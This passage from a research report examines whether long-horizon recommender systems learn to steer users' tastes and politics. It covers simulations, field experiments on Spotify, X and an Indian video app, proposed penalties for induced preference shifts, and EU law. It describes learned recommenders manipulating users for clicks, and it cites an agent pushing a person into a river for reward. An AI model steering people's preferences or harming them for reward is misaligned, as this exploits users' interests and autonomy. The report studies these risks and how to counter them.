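The polarizing recommender gathered the remaining users near −0.8 and 0.8. It typically began by showing moderate users posts they already agreed with, then moved to extreme ones once they were clicking regularly. It also showed far-left posts to some people just right of centre, which in this model pushes them further right. Sparr describes the push as leftward, but the equation gives the opposite direction. About half of the centrist users quit before the recommender could move them. The depolarizing recommender worked similarly in the opposite direction, showing right-wing users right-wing posts until they were likely to click on milder ones.

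Sparr regards the lost clicks and users as a strong argument against deploying such systems. The argument is stronger for depolarization than for polarization, which lost one percentage point of clicks and three points of users compared with the ordinary recommender. Somebody who had bought a platform for political reasons might well accept those losses. Depolarizing people was harder, probably because opposing posts push them further from the centre and so only help the polarizing recommender.

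An operator could favour one side by boosting chosen posts by hand, but reinforcement learning can tailor the sequence of posts to each user. Sparr's recommenders learned these sequences over a million training sessions with simulated people. A real operator would need either a very accurate model of how opinions change or a great many users to experiment on, and Sparr says the thesis does not show that such steering is possible today.

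### How much depends on the simulated user

Like the recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained, Sparr's ordinary recommender aimed to collect clicks from users whose politics it could change. It moved people towards two points near the original peaks of left-wing and right-wing opinion, and left fewer of them with extreme views. The results differ because the simulated users click differently. In Sparr's model, the chance of a click depends on the distance between user and post, so an extremist who sees extreme posts clicks no more than a moderate who sees moderate ones. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, polarization itself raises the chance of a click, from as little as 0.3 to as much as 0.75. Polarizing people therefore earns the recommender extra clicks in their model but hardly any in Sparr's, although both models are loosely based on the same research.

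How long a change in opinion lasts matters just as much. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* draws on hedonic adaptation, the psychological theory that opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. Neither political simulation includes this. For the same strong-left user, with a growth factor of 1.1, showing one right-wing post loses 0.3 clicks and raises the chance of a click on each later post by 0.04. If the change is permanent, the remaining 29 posts get 1.16 extra clicks. If half of it wears off after every post, they get only 0.08, which is less than the 0.3 lost, so steering reduces total clicks.

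Users may also resist by reading less. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, prove that this can prevent or limit unwanted shifts while users still benefit from the platform. The users in the two political simulations never read less in order to resist such shifts.

These experiments show that a standard algorithm can learn from clicks alone to steer users, without a malicious designer or access to users' tastes. The strategy it learns can include a detour that loses clicks for several recommendations in a row. A learner won't always find such a strategy, as Carvalho's failures with 100 people show. The experiments also can't show how often such strategies would work on real users, because the researchers decided how the simulated users respond.

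The choice of simulated user also affects recommenders meant for real people. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a recommender with 1.7 billion parameters that learns from a larger model's predictions of user engagement and performs about as well as much bigger general-purpose models. If a simulator of this kind treats tastes as fixed, training can't reward the recommender for changing them. If it treats interests that users already had as newly created by the recommendations, the recommender may learn to steer people in ways that work only in the simulator.

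## Evidence from real users

Experiments on real users can test the assumptions behind these simulations. They need to test whether recommendations change what people choose, whether they change what people like once the recommender is gone, and whether a long-horizon objective changes tastes more than a myopic one. There is most evidence on the first question, less on the second, and least on the third.

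### What people say and choose

Many sites show a predicted rating beside each item. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports laboratory experiments on whether that number affects how people rate the item themselves. In one, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom, and most also saw an invented prediction of their own rating, out of five stars. People who saw a prediction of 4.5 before the episode rated it 3.48 on average, those who saw 1.5 rated it 2.78, and those who saw no prediction rated it 3.22. The gap between the first two groups is 0.71 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

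In the second experiment, with 197 people, a working recommender made the predictions and the researchers raised or lowered some of them by 1.5 stars. The gap was 0.53 standard deviations. In the third, 61 people rated jokes, and each star of distortion moved their ratings by 0.35 stars on average.

The predicted rating probably changed the ratings people gave more than their enjoyment, since it had about the same effect when they saw it after watching the episode. It had no significant effect when the researchers described the recommender as an early prototype. Still, distorted ratings are a problem for a system that learns from them. If Ben would have given a joke three stars but the site predicts four, he might give it 3.35. The system then trains on that rating, and its prediction looks more accurate than it was.

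Streaming services let researchers study choices on a much larger scale. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in 2019, their home screens included a shelf of ten suggested podcasts. For one group, a neural network picked the podcasts using each user's music history and demographic data. The other group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country. The personalized shelf raised podcast streams by 28.9%, entirely because more people tried podcasts.

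It also narrowed what each listener played. Holtz and colleagues measured variety by *Shannon entropy*,

$$-\sum_c s_c \ln s_c,$$

where $s_c$ is the share of a user's streams in category *c*. This is 0 if everything comes from one category and 0.69 if listening splits evenly between two. Among people who played at least one podcast, it was 11.5% lower with the personalized shelf, while a measure of how much listeners differed from one another rose by 6%. The first comparison isn't strictly fair, because the personalized shelf drew in extra listeners who may have had narrower interests. But in a revised version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues estimated a similar drop of 11.3% for people who would have played a podcast with either shelf.

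Outside experiments, it is harder to tell what causes what. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) found that listening through recommendations was associated with less varied listening, and that users whose listening became more varied were moving away from recommendations. In a randomized test, recommendations also worked better for users with less varied listening. These users may use recommendations more, which would explain at least part of the association.

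*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studied the effect of removing personalization. From February to December 2023, an Indian video and image app similar to TikTok, given the pseudonym TipTop, showed randomly chosen posts to about two million of its 200 million users. Kalra analyzed 231,814 active Hindi-language users, of whom 63,041 had the random feed and the rest the normal one. The main outcome was engagement with "toxic" posts, meaning those that Google's Perspective software rated as abusive. Most of the toxic political posts attacked India's Muslim minority.

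In the first month, people with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts, shared 20% fewer, and spent 35% less time on the app. Exposure rose for some users and fell for others, because a random feed moves everyone towards the same mix. The users who had previously seen the most toxic content saw 49% less of it than similar users with the normal feed, and shared 34% less. Those who had seen the least saw 13 toxic posts a month instead of 10, but did not share more of them.

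In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly picked the next one from four recommendations. For some participants, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video, and for others, three did. With three, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Picking at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the change in recommendations is enough to explain the change in what people watched.

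### What remains when the recommendations stop

A user's clicks can change without any change in taste. Suppose Ben clicks on half of the genre A videos he sees and a fifth of those from genre B. The site used to show him 80 videos from A and 20 from B, and now shows him 40 from A and 60 from B. His clicks on B rise from 4 to 12, and B's share of his clicks rises from 9% to 38%, although he likes both genres as much as before. Clicks per showing are a better measure of taste, but they also depend on where each video appears and which B videos the recommender picks.

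Behaviour that continues after an experiment can also mislead, because the recommender has a record of what happened. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomized experiment in which a temporary content moderation campaign made a platform more engaging even after the campaign ended. The evidence, including a change in the mix of categories in users' feeds, suggests that the recommender had learned from the behaviour the campaign caused. Users could have behaved differently even if their tastes had not changed, because they were seeing different things.

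A good test therefore gives both groups the same recommendations at the end. Google's experiment with search ads did this, so it is good evidence of a lasting change in users. However, the change was more in their trust in ads than in their liking for particular kinds of item.

On Spotify, by contrast, the personalized shelf's effects on the amount and variety of listening shrank quickly or disappeared once the two-week experiment ended. The exposure had been slight, since the shelf vanished as soon as a user played any podcast. Spotify also varied how often podcasts appeared on the home screen in the following months, which makes the later results harder to interpret. During the experiment, the shelf also raised podcast streams from other parts of the app by 10%. Holtz and colleagues took this as a sign that recommendations can affect what people look for on their own, though some of these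 listeners may have been returning to a podcast they had found on the shelf.

The strongest recent evidence of a lasting effect comes from X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active US users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. They assigned the feeds at random, so some users had to switch in each direction. The table shows the results for three outcomes.

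| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks investigations of Trump are unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch detectably changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other side.

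Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, some users began to follow them, and those follows remain when the algorithm is off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't. The recommender had led users to add links to the graph, and those links continued to determine what they saw.

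This could also explain an earlier result. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. If the algorithm had already changed whom people followed, switching to a chronological feed would not have reversed those changes.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. Participants answered the final survey while still using their assigned feeds, so nobody measured whether the new opinions lasted after the algorithm was switched off. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may be easier to influence for some other reason. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might matter. Political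 opinions are also only an indirect measure of taste. The accounts people follow are a more direct one, since following an account is a choice about what to see.

Kalra reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that users' tastes are largely fixed. People with the random feed became 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one. (The increase is about 10% if calculated only from the average numbers of views and shares.) If people had a fixed chance of sharing each toxic post, that rate should have stayed the same. The rise is consistent with people wanting to share a certain amount of this material and becoming less choosy when it is scarce. Either way, seeing less of it for a month did not make them want it less.

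A later survey of more than 8,000 of these users found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage points. The effects on X in the table were between about 4 and 7 points, so the survey might have missed an effect as small as the smallest of these. The treatment was also weaker than it sounds, because users had spent only about seven hours a month on TipTop before the experiment, roughly a tenth of the time that people in India typically spend on social media, and those most drawn to toxic content reported spending more time on other platforms. Kalra also estimates that a 1% cut in exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%, but the model behind that figure assumes fixed preferences, so the figure can't be evidence that preferences are fixed.

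Liu and colleagues found little change in attitudes even straight after people watched the videos. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), their first three experiments could reliably detect effects of the recommendations as small as 0.02 to 0.04. The researchers found two such effects, of 0.03 and 0.05, both in the same experiment. The videos could change minds, since the choice of the first video had estimated effects on moderates two or three times as large as the smallest detectable one, but adding one more like-minded video to each set of four mostly did not change them.

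### Slow changes and effects on other people

Participants in those experiments watched for an average of 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues point out that this is long for persuasion research, where the median exposure in comparable studies was 101 seconds. It is still very short compared with years of using YouTube, and they do not rule out effects that build up over months.

Slow changes take large or long experiments to detect. An experiment needs about $15.7/d^2$ people in each group to find a difference of *d* standard deviations four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. If a feed changed the average user's tastes by 0.01 standard deviations a month, a one-month test would need about 157,000 people per group. After a year at the same rate, the change would reach 0.12 standard deviations, and about 1,100 people per group would be enough. But researchers would have to keep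 the groups comparable for that year while users left and the platform altered its algorithm. Multiplying the result of a short test by the number of months would be a guess, because nobody knows whether such changes keep adding up, level off or reverse.

Experiments on individuals also miss effects that spread through the graph. Suppose that a new recommender changes a user's taste directly by *d*, and that having friends who use it adds up to *s*:

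$$\text{change}_u = d\,T_u + s\,F_u.$$

Here $T_u$ is 1 if user *u* has the new recommender and 0 otherwise, and $F_u$ is the share of *u*'s friends who have it. If the company picks users at random, $F_u$ is the same on average in both groups, so the difference between the groups is *d*, however large *s* is. If the company launches the recommender for everyone, tastes change by *d* + *s*. If *s* is twice *d*, the experiment would measure only a third of the effect of a full launch.

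Statisticians call this problem *interference*. One remedy is to randomize whole communities, so that most of a user's friends are in the same group as the user. This takes many more users, because members of a community resemble each other, so each one adds less information. With communities of 1,000 users and a correlation of only 0.01 between members, the experiment needs 11 times as many users.

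Kalra argues that interference was small on TipTop because its users rarely follow each other and only 1% had the random feed, too few to give creators a reason to change what they made. This makes the comparison between the two groups cleaner, but it also means the experiment cannot show what creators would do if everyone had a random feed. The experiment on X has the same limitation, since a few thousand participants could hardly affect what activists post. If the algorithm leads millions of people to follow activist accounts, those accounts have more reason to post and more people to reach, and an experiment on individuals leaves out both effects.

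The treatment and control groups can also affect each other through the recommender. If one model trains on everyone's clicks, a change in the treated users' behaviour changes what the control group sees.

### The missing comparison of objectives

No published experiment appears to have compared how much real users' tastes change under a long-horizon objective and under a myopic one. Holtz and colleagues compared two ways of picking podcasts, Kalra compared a personalized feed with a random one, and Gauthier and colleagues compared an algorithm with chronological order. None of them varied the recommender's planning horizon.

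The YouTube homepage test by Ie and colleagues comes closest. It made the right comparison, but the published result covers only engagement. The other platform tests of long-horizon methods likewise reported outcomes such as retention or revenue.

An experiment to fill this gap could start from the YouTube design. One group of communities would get a myopic recommender, a second would get the same model with a long horizon, and a third would get an unpersonalized list, to show how much tastes change anyway. Each model would train only on its own group's data, because simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest that a myopic model trained on a long-horizon recommender's logs can learn to steer users. The experiment would need to run well beyond the planning horizon, perhaps for six months.

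The platform could measure taste by reserving about 1% of recommendations in every group for items drawn at random from one fixed set and always shown in the same position on the screen. Everyone would then respond to comparable items, regardless of how their recommender ranked items. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports that Netflix has already randomized exposure on a large scale, in a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users. Each group saw more titles from one category, such as television series, in place of randomly chosen others.

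After six months, all users would get the same recommender, which would have no access to data recorded during the experiment, and the random items would continue for another two or three months. Differences that persisted through this period would be lasting taste shifts. Surveys could measure whether people were glad of the change, and unprompted searches would show whether they now looked for different things.

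A larger taste shift in the long-horizon group would not prove steering. The planner might show more varied items because variety brings people back, and tastes might change as a side effect. Researchers could look for recommendations where the planner passed over an item with a higher chance of an immediate click. If the planner was steering, it should have done this mostly with users whose tastes were easy to change. Those users' responses to the random items should then have moved towards what the planner had been showing them, and the planner should later have recovered the clicks it gave up.

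Detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations would take about 39,000 users per group, or about 430,000 with communities like those above. Kuaishou has run far larger tests, but outsiders could not run this one because platforms don't let users change the discount factor. Gauthier and colleagues could work without X's cooperation because X let users choose their feed.

A real effect may therefore be going unreported. Theory and simulations show that a capable planner will steer users if their tastes are easy enough to change, and the companies that could check have published little beyond engagement and revenue. The null results are only limited reassurance, because they come from systems that probably weren't optimized to change anyone. TipTop's algorithm scores posts by predicted engagement, so it looks myopic, and Liu and colleagues slanted their recommendations by a fixed rule. A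 recommender that learned which sequence of videos influenced each person might have more effect than either.

It is also possible that steering real people doesn't pay. In the earlier example, Ben clicks on A half the time, and each showing of B raises his chance of clicking on B by 0.1 from a starting value of 0.2. Suppose now that a fraction *w* of all his extra interest in B wears off before the next visit. If the site shows him only B, the extra interest levels off at

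$$\frac{0.1\,(1-w)}{w}.$$

When *w* is above 0.25, his chance of clicking on B never reaches 0.5, so with equal margins no discount factor makes the detour worthwhile. The Spotify effects faded within weeks, which is consistent with this, but the relevant figure is how much they fade between one visit and the next, which nobody has published. Noise could also protect users, because a planner may never learn which recommendations to use if the effect of each is tiny and differs from person to person.

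The results from X suggest that a recommender can keep getting clicks after a user's interest fades. If it gets Ben to follow a channel devoted to B, it changes the graph as well as his taste. He will keep seeing the channel's videos after his interest has dropped back, and an objective that counts the resulting clicks rewards the recommendation that led him to follow it.

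## Technical and legal limits on steering

A company that wants to optimize over a long horizon without steering users can penalize the recommender for changing their tastes or stop counting the rewards from those changes. Both approaches need an estimate of how tastes would have developed otherwise, and somebody has to decide which alternative to compare with. Lawmakers have mostly focused instead on the features users see on their screens.

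### Penalizing predicted taste shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to forecast a recommender's effect on users' tastes before deployment. A neural network estimates a user's current tastes from ordinary logs of the pages the user saw and the items they picked. Because the logs don't record tastes, training assumes that the probability of choosing an item rises exponentially with how much the user likes it. This rule turns the estimated tastes into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what people picked.

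To forecast how a new policy would affect Ben's tastes, the software lets the policy choose a page, draws Ben's choice from the predicted probabilities, adds both to his record and repeats. It then averages many such runs. The software can also estimate the tastes Ben had when he arrived and simulate forward from there to show how they might have developed under a different recommender.

The penalty compares how much Ben likes each chosen item with how much he would have liked it otherwise. Let $x_t$ be the item he picks at step *t* and $u_t$ his tastes at that time, so that his liking is the inner product $x_t^\top u_t$. His initial tastes are $u_0$, and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ are the tastes he would have had by then under random recommendations. The recommender maximizes the expected value of

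$$\sum_t \left[x_t^\top u_t - \lambda_1\,(x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_0) - \lambda_2\,(x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}})\right].$$

Collecting terms and rescaling gives a simpler form:

$$\sum_t \left[x_t^\top u_t + \nu_1\, x_t^\top u_0 + \nu_2\, x_t^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right].$$

Each choice therefore gets three scores, one for each version of Ben. Carroll and colleagues gave them equal weight.

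The same idea works with clicks. On the video site from earlier, showing Ben only genre B for ten visits gets 5.9 clicks as his tastes change, but would get only 2.0 if he kept his initial tastes. Showing only genre A gets 5.0 in either case. If the recommender's reward also includes the clicks Ben would make with his initial tastes, A becomes the better plan when those clicks have a weight above 0.3.

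The formula does not measure how much tastes change. A recommender could change Ben's political views without penalty, as long as everything he picked would have pleased the earlier Ben just as much.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes, like the items, are represented as directions on a circle. Most users start near 130 degrees, and their tastes move towards whatever they expect to enjoy on the coming pages. Under random recommendations, they tend to drift towards 80 degrees. Users' choices are least random near 270 degrees, so a recommender can get the most engagement from them there. The long-horizon recommender drove users to that region, and the myopic one did so to a lesser degree. Carroll and colleagues chose this set-up so that steering would increase engagement, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. The experiment can therefore test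 whether the penalty works, but it can't measure how often a company would need it.

| Score | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without the penalty got the most engagement, but with their initial tastes, users would have been indifferent, on average, to the items they ended up choosing. With the penalty, users chose items that they would have liked even more with their initial tastes than they did when they chose them.

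The penalized long-horizon recommender has the highest sum of the three scores, as expected, because training maximized that sum. The 30% fall in its engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues describe this as a slight loss, but it left engagement below that of the plain myopic recommender. A company that cared only about engagement, but had to give up the steering policy, would do better to set the discount factor to 0 than to add the penalty. The penalized myopic recommender did better still, although Carroll and colleagues call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary.

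The recommenders in the table trained directly on the simulated users. A real company would have to use the forecasting model both to train its recommender and to judge the result. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the model correctly ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. But it estimated the unpenalized one's total score at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. A company that approved any recommender with an estimated score above a fixed threshold could therefore approve one whose true score was below it.

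The logs were also unusually informative because, according to the researchers, the recommenders that produced the 7,500 training histories chose pages without regard to the user. Logs from an ordinary recommender make it much harder to tell whether a recommendation created an interest or found an existing one, as in the game simulation by Zhu and colleagues.

### Ignoring rewards that flow through taste

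*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) changes the incentive instead of penalizing the outcome. It calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Users' tastes fit this description. In training, the software scores each recommendation as if tastes followed some default course whatever the recommender did, while everything else responded as usual. This cuts the arrows from recommendations to later tastes in the causal diagram described earlier.

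If *U* is the total reward, *a* a recommendation and $Z_a$ the tastes that follow from it, ordinary training chooses *a* to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_a)\right].$$

A *path-specific objective* puts in the tastes that would have followed from a default recommendation $\bar a$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\right].$$

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the designer fill in these tastes by simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how tastes change naturally, or holding tastes at their current values. Everitt and colleagues' frozen model of a user's tastes is a version of the last option.

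Shortening the horizon also removes the rewards that flow through taste, but it removes every other later reward too. Suppose that Ben's video site also has clickbait, which he clicks on with probability 0.6. Each time he sees it, there is a 20% chance that he never comes back. Without discounting, three recommenders would treat his next ten visits differently:

| Recommender | What Ben sees | Expected clicks |
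|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Clickbait every time | 2.7 |
| Ordinary long-horizon | Genre B every time | 5.9 |
| Path-specific, tastes held at current values | Genre A nine times, then clickbait | 5.1 |

The path-specific recommender avoids clickbait until the last visit, when there are no later visits to lose. It has no reason to start showing B, because the score ignores changes in what Ben likes. This assumes that the designer accepts influencing whether Ben returns. Farquhar and colleagues made the same choice in their experiment because they considered it acceptable to build loyalty through good service.

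An example of the effect is an agent that has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person blocks the short path. The agent can take the long way for a reward of 1, or push the person into a river and take the short way for a reward of 10. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push the person. With a path-specific objective, the agent takes the long way, but if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short way.

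A path-specific recommender would likewise respond if Ben became interested in politics on his own. This answers part of Kasirzadeh and Evans's objection to relying on a user's old tastes. But the recommender would also exploit changes it had caused by accident. In one version of the ice-cream problem, the agent acts at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person in by mistake and then deliberately uses the open path.

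Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on the simulated news site from Krueger and colleagues. All three ways of filling in tastes slowed the shift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues tried, slowed the shift at first but eventually increased it.

Even so, the simulated users' interests kept shifting, because the users became more interested in whatever they saw, including random articles. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended side effects are harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter influences from many directions. Tastes are not stable in most of the models described earlier, where even a myopic recommender can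 narrow them.

The method also requires the designer to have a correct causal diagram, a way to measure tastes, and a forecast of how they would develop by default. Beyond a single step, even a perfect experiment could not supply the necessary data. Scoring a plan that starts with a B video requires estimating how Ben would behave after watching it if he had the tastes of somebody who hadn't watched it. Nobody can put Ben in that position, so the estimate has to come from a simulator or from further assumptions.

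If the designer cuts only the path through taste, other paths remain. For example, the site would still gain clicks by getting Ben to follow a channel devoted to B. The designer could treat the list of channels Ben follows as delicate too, but then the recommender would get no credit for finding him a channel he is glad to follow for years.

### Choosing a baseline

The choice of default can decide the result. If the video site picked A or B at random, Ben's chance of clicking on B would rise to about 0.55 by his eighth visit, higher than his chance of clicking on A. From then on, the random-recommendation term in Carroll and colleagues' objective would favour B, while the term based on his initial tastes would continue to favour A.

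Carroll and colleagues could not simulate how tastes would develop if people knew the whole catalogue and chose freely from it, so they used random recommendations as a rough substitute. But a random selection reflects whatever the catalogue contains. If most uploads are clickbait, the "natural" course for Ben is to be shown mostly clickbait, and anyone who uploads enough videos can shift the baseline.

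Using a person's initial tastes as the baseline avoids this problem, but it treats every new interest as suspect, as does the stationary-tastes objective described earlier. Somebody who arrives with a taste for gambling videos might be glad to lose it. Carroll and colleagues do not want a system designed to keep tastes fixed, and they combine the two baselines partly to limit the faults of each. They also point out that ordinary engagement objectives already involve a judgment about taste shifts, because they penalize none of them.

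Mariano and Frasca use a third baseline in their control designs, the opinions users would settle on without recommendations. Friends still influence one another in this baseline, and on a real platform, earlier recommendations may have determined who follows whom. If Ben follows twenty activists because the site suggested them, a forecast of his opinions "without the recommender" still includes the activists' influence.

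Their condition on the engagement weight, derived earlier, keeps the optimal policy stable, but it does not keep opinions close to the baseline. Take one user with one opinion *x* and an inner belief of 1, who sees recommendations *u*:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (u - x) + 0.3\,(1 - x).$$

Without a recommender, the first term disappears and the opinion settles at 1. In a test with 20 users, Mariano and Frasca gave deviation a weight of 1, polarization 0.4 and effort 1.5. If we leave out the term they added for mismatched recommendations, the policy is stable with these weights for any engagement weight below about 2.9. The best policy then holds this user's opinion at 0.47 with an engagement weight of 0.6, as in their test, and at 1.77 with a weight of 2.5.

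Both policies are stable, and both keep the user well away from 1. The higher weight makes the opinion more extreme. The lower weight moves it about halfway to neutral, because the designer also penalized polarization, which the formula measures as distance from 0. That penalty is a judgement about which opinions people should have, and some users would object to it as much as to the pursuit of engagement.

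Other recommenders change their users on purpose. *Trajectory-Based Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (Schaffter, Bounekkar and Negre, 2026) describes software that guides a user from a starting state to a target. Its main example is education, where the state is a student's mastery of several skills. Each learning resource improves some of these skills, and all the skills fade a little over time. The software plans several steps ahead and shows the student a short list of resources. After the student picks one, the software updates its estimate of the student's mastery and plans again.

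The paper simulates how a student's skills could develop over 50 steps, using 80 invented resources, and stresses that these synthetic results do not represent real students. Its published cost function leaves out the target. It penalizes the size of the student's state, which, read literally, would favour a student who knows nothing. Penalizing the distance between the state and the target would fix this.

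People can at least argue about a target that is explicit. A student who enrols in a Spanish course has asked to learn to read Spanish novels, and may well come to enjoy them, while a user who opens a video site has not asked for anything comparable. In Schaffter and colleagues' system, though, the designer still specifies the target, and the student can choose only from the listed resources.

A taste shift is easiest to defend when the user requested it, knew roughly how the recommender would bring it about, and can stop it. Approval afterwards is weaker evidence. By his final tastes, Ben prefers B to A whatever B is, so he would then approve almost any successful steering. If only the earlier Ben is asked, he may reject changes he would later welcome, because people often cannot tell in advance what they will come to value. A cautious designer could require approval both before and after,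 but this would rule out some changes that the later Ben would be glad of.

At present, the company usually makes this choice, often without noticing. Competition could let people choose between recommenders with different goals, as in Carvalho's simulation, but only if users could tell how each one was affecting them. A company could also ask its users directly, though none of the designs above does this. Ben might tell the site that he wants more documentaries and less politics, and the site could use this request as its baseline until he changed it.

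### What the law reaches

A law can target a feature, such as infinite scroll, or the objective that determines what appears as the user scrolls. The measures below differ in how directly they target that objective.

| Measure | Status | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, rules on recommenders | In force | Disclosure, choice of feed and management of risks |
| EU findings on Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary, July 2026 | Features and, in general terms, the objective |
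| EU AI Act, ban on manipulative techniques | In force since February 2025 | Harmful techniques, whatever the objective |
| Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube | Jury verdict, March 2026 | Liability for past harm |
| Australian opt-out | Proposed | Choice of feed |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed, November 2026 | Mostly features and sales practices |

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options users have to change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and must assess and reduce the serious risks from their services, including their recommenders. A platform can probably meet the disclosure duty by naming predicted engagement as a criterion, without saying whether its software adds up engagement over an hour or a year.

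Letting users choose their feed protects those who use the option, but it does not change the objective for everyone else. It may also come too late, because users may still follow the accounts the algorithm led them to, as the experiment on X suggests. An opt-out such as Australia's would have the same weakness unless it also let users undo those follows.

The duty to reduce risks goes further. On 10 July 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta had broken the Act (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations, and said Meta had not properly assessed the risks to users' physical and mental well-being. Most of the changes it wants concern features. Meta would switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and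 introduce effective screen-time breaks. But the Commission also wants Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented", which would change the objective the system optimizes.

That phrase is vague. If Meta replaced a reward for clicks with a reward for return visits over the next year, it could reasonably call the new system less focused on engagement. As the earlier examples show, the longer horizon would remove some of the incentive for clickbait but add an incentive to change what users like. A more precise demand would specify which rewards count, over what period, and how the company must measure changes in users' tastes. The Commission could also ask for the kind of long experiment that no platform has published.

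The findings are preliminary, and Meta can examine the evidence and reply. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A separate investigation continues into "rabbit hole" effects, in which recommendations might exploit minors' vulnerabilities and inexperience. It is more relevant to steering than the complaint about addictive design, because a rabbit hole is a sequence of recommendations rather than an interface feature. The Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against TikTok over addictive design in February 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*.

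Critics doubt that the Act supports such demands. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and argues that the decision makes more sense as a strategic and symbolic move. The risk rules are broad, and a court might want a clearer connection between a general duty to reduce risks and an order to change a particular ranking system. But a law that listed forbidden features would let a company get the same effect through the posts it chooses to show.

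The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. Because the effect is enough, the ban could cover a recommender that learned to steer without anyone intending it. But it applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

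Ben's move from genre A to genre B would almost certainly not qualify, because he sees ordinary videos, clicks on the ones he likes and suffers no obvious harm. Gradual steering towards gambling or self-harm might qualify, but a regulator would have to prove what he would have chosen without the steering. This requires the same comparison with a baseline that makes the technical methods difficult, and a court would have to accept the comparison.

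In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a lawsuit over harm to a young user. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers in such cases tend to focus on how companies designed their products. If enough similar cases succeed, companies will have to weigh expected damages against a user's lifetime value, though such verdicts don't specify what to optimize. This financial pressure affects the recommender's objective only where people can trace serious harm to a product and afford to sue, so a small taste shift in each of a hundred million users would probably never reach a jury.

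The European Commission published the most recent proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026 and announced it in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). The act would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations and notes that Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the proposal would blacklist deceptive interface designs, ban loot boxes for minors, and add an off switch for addictive features and subscriptions.

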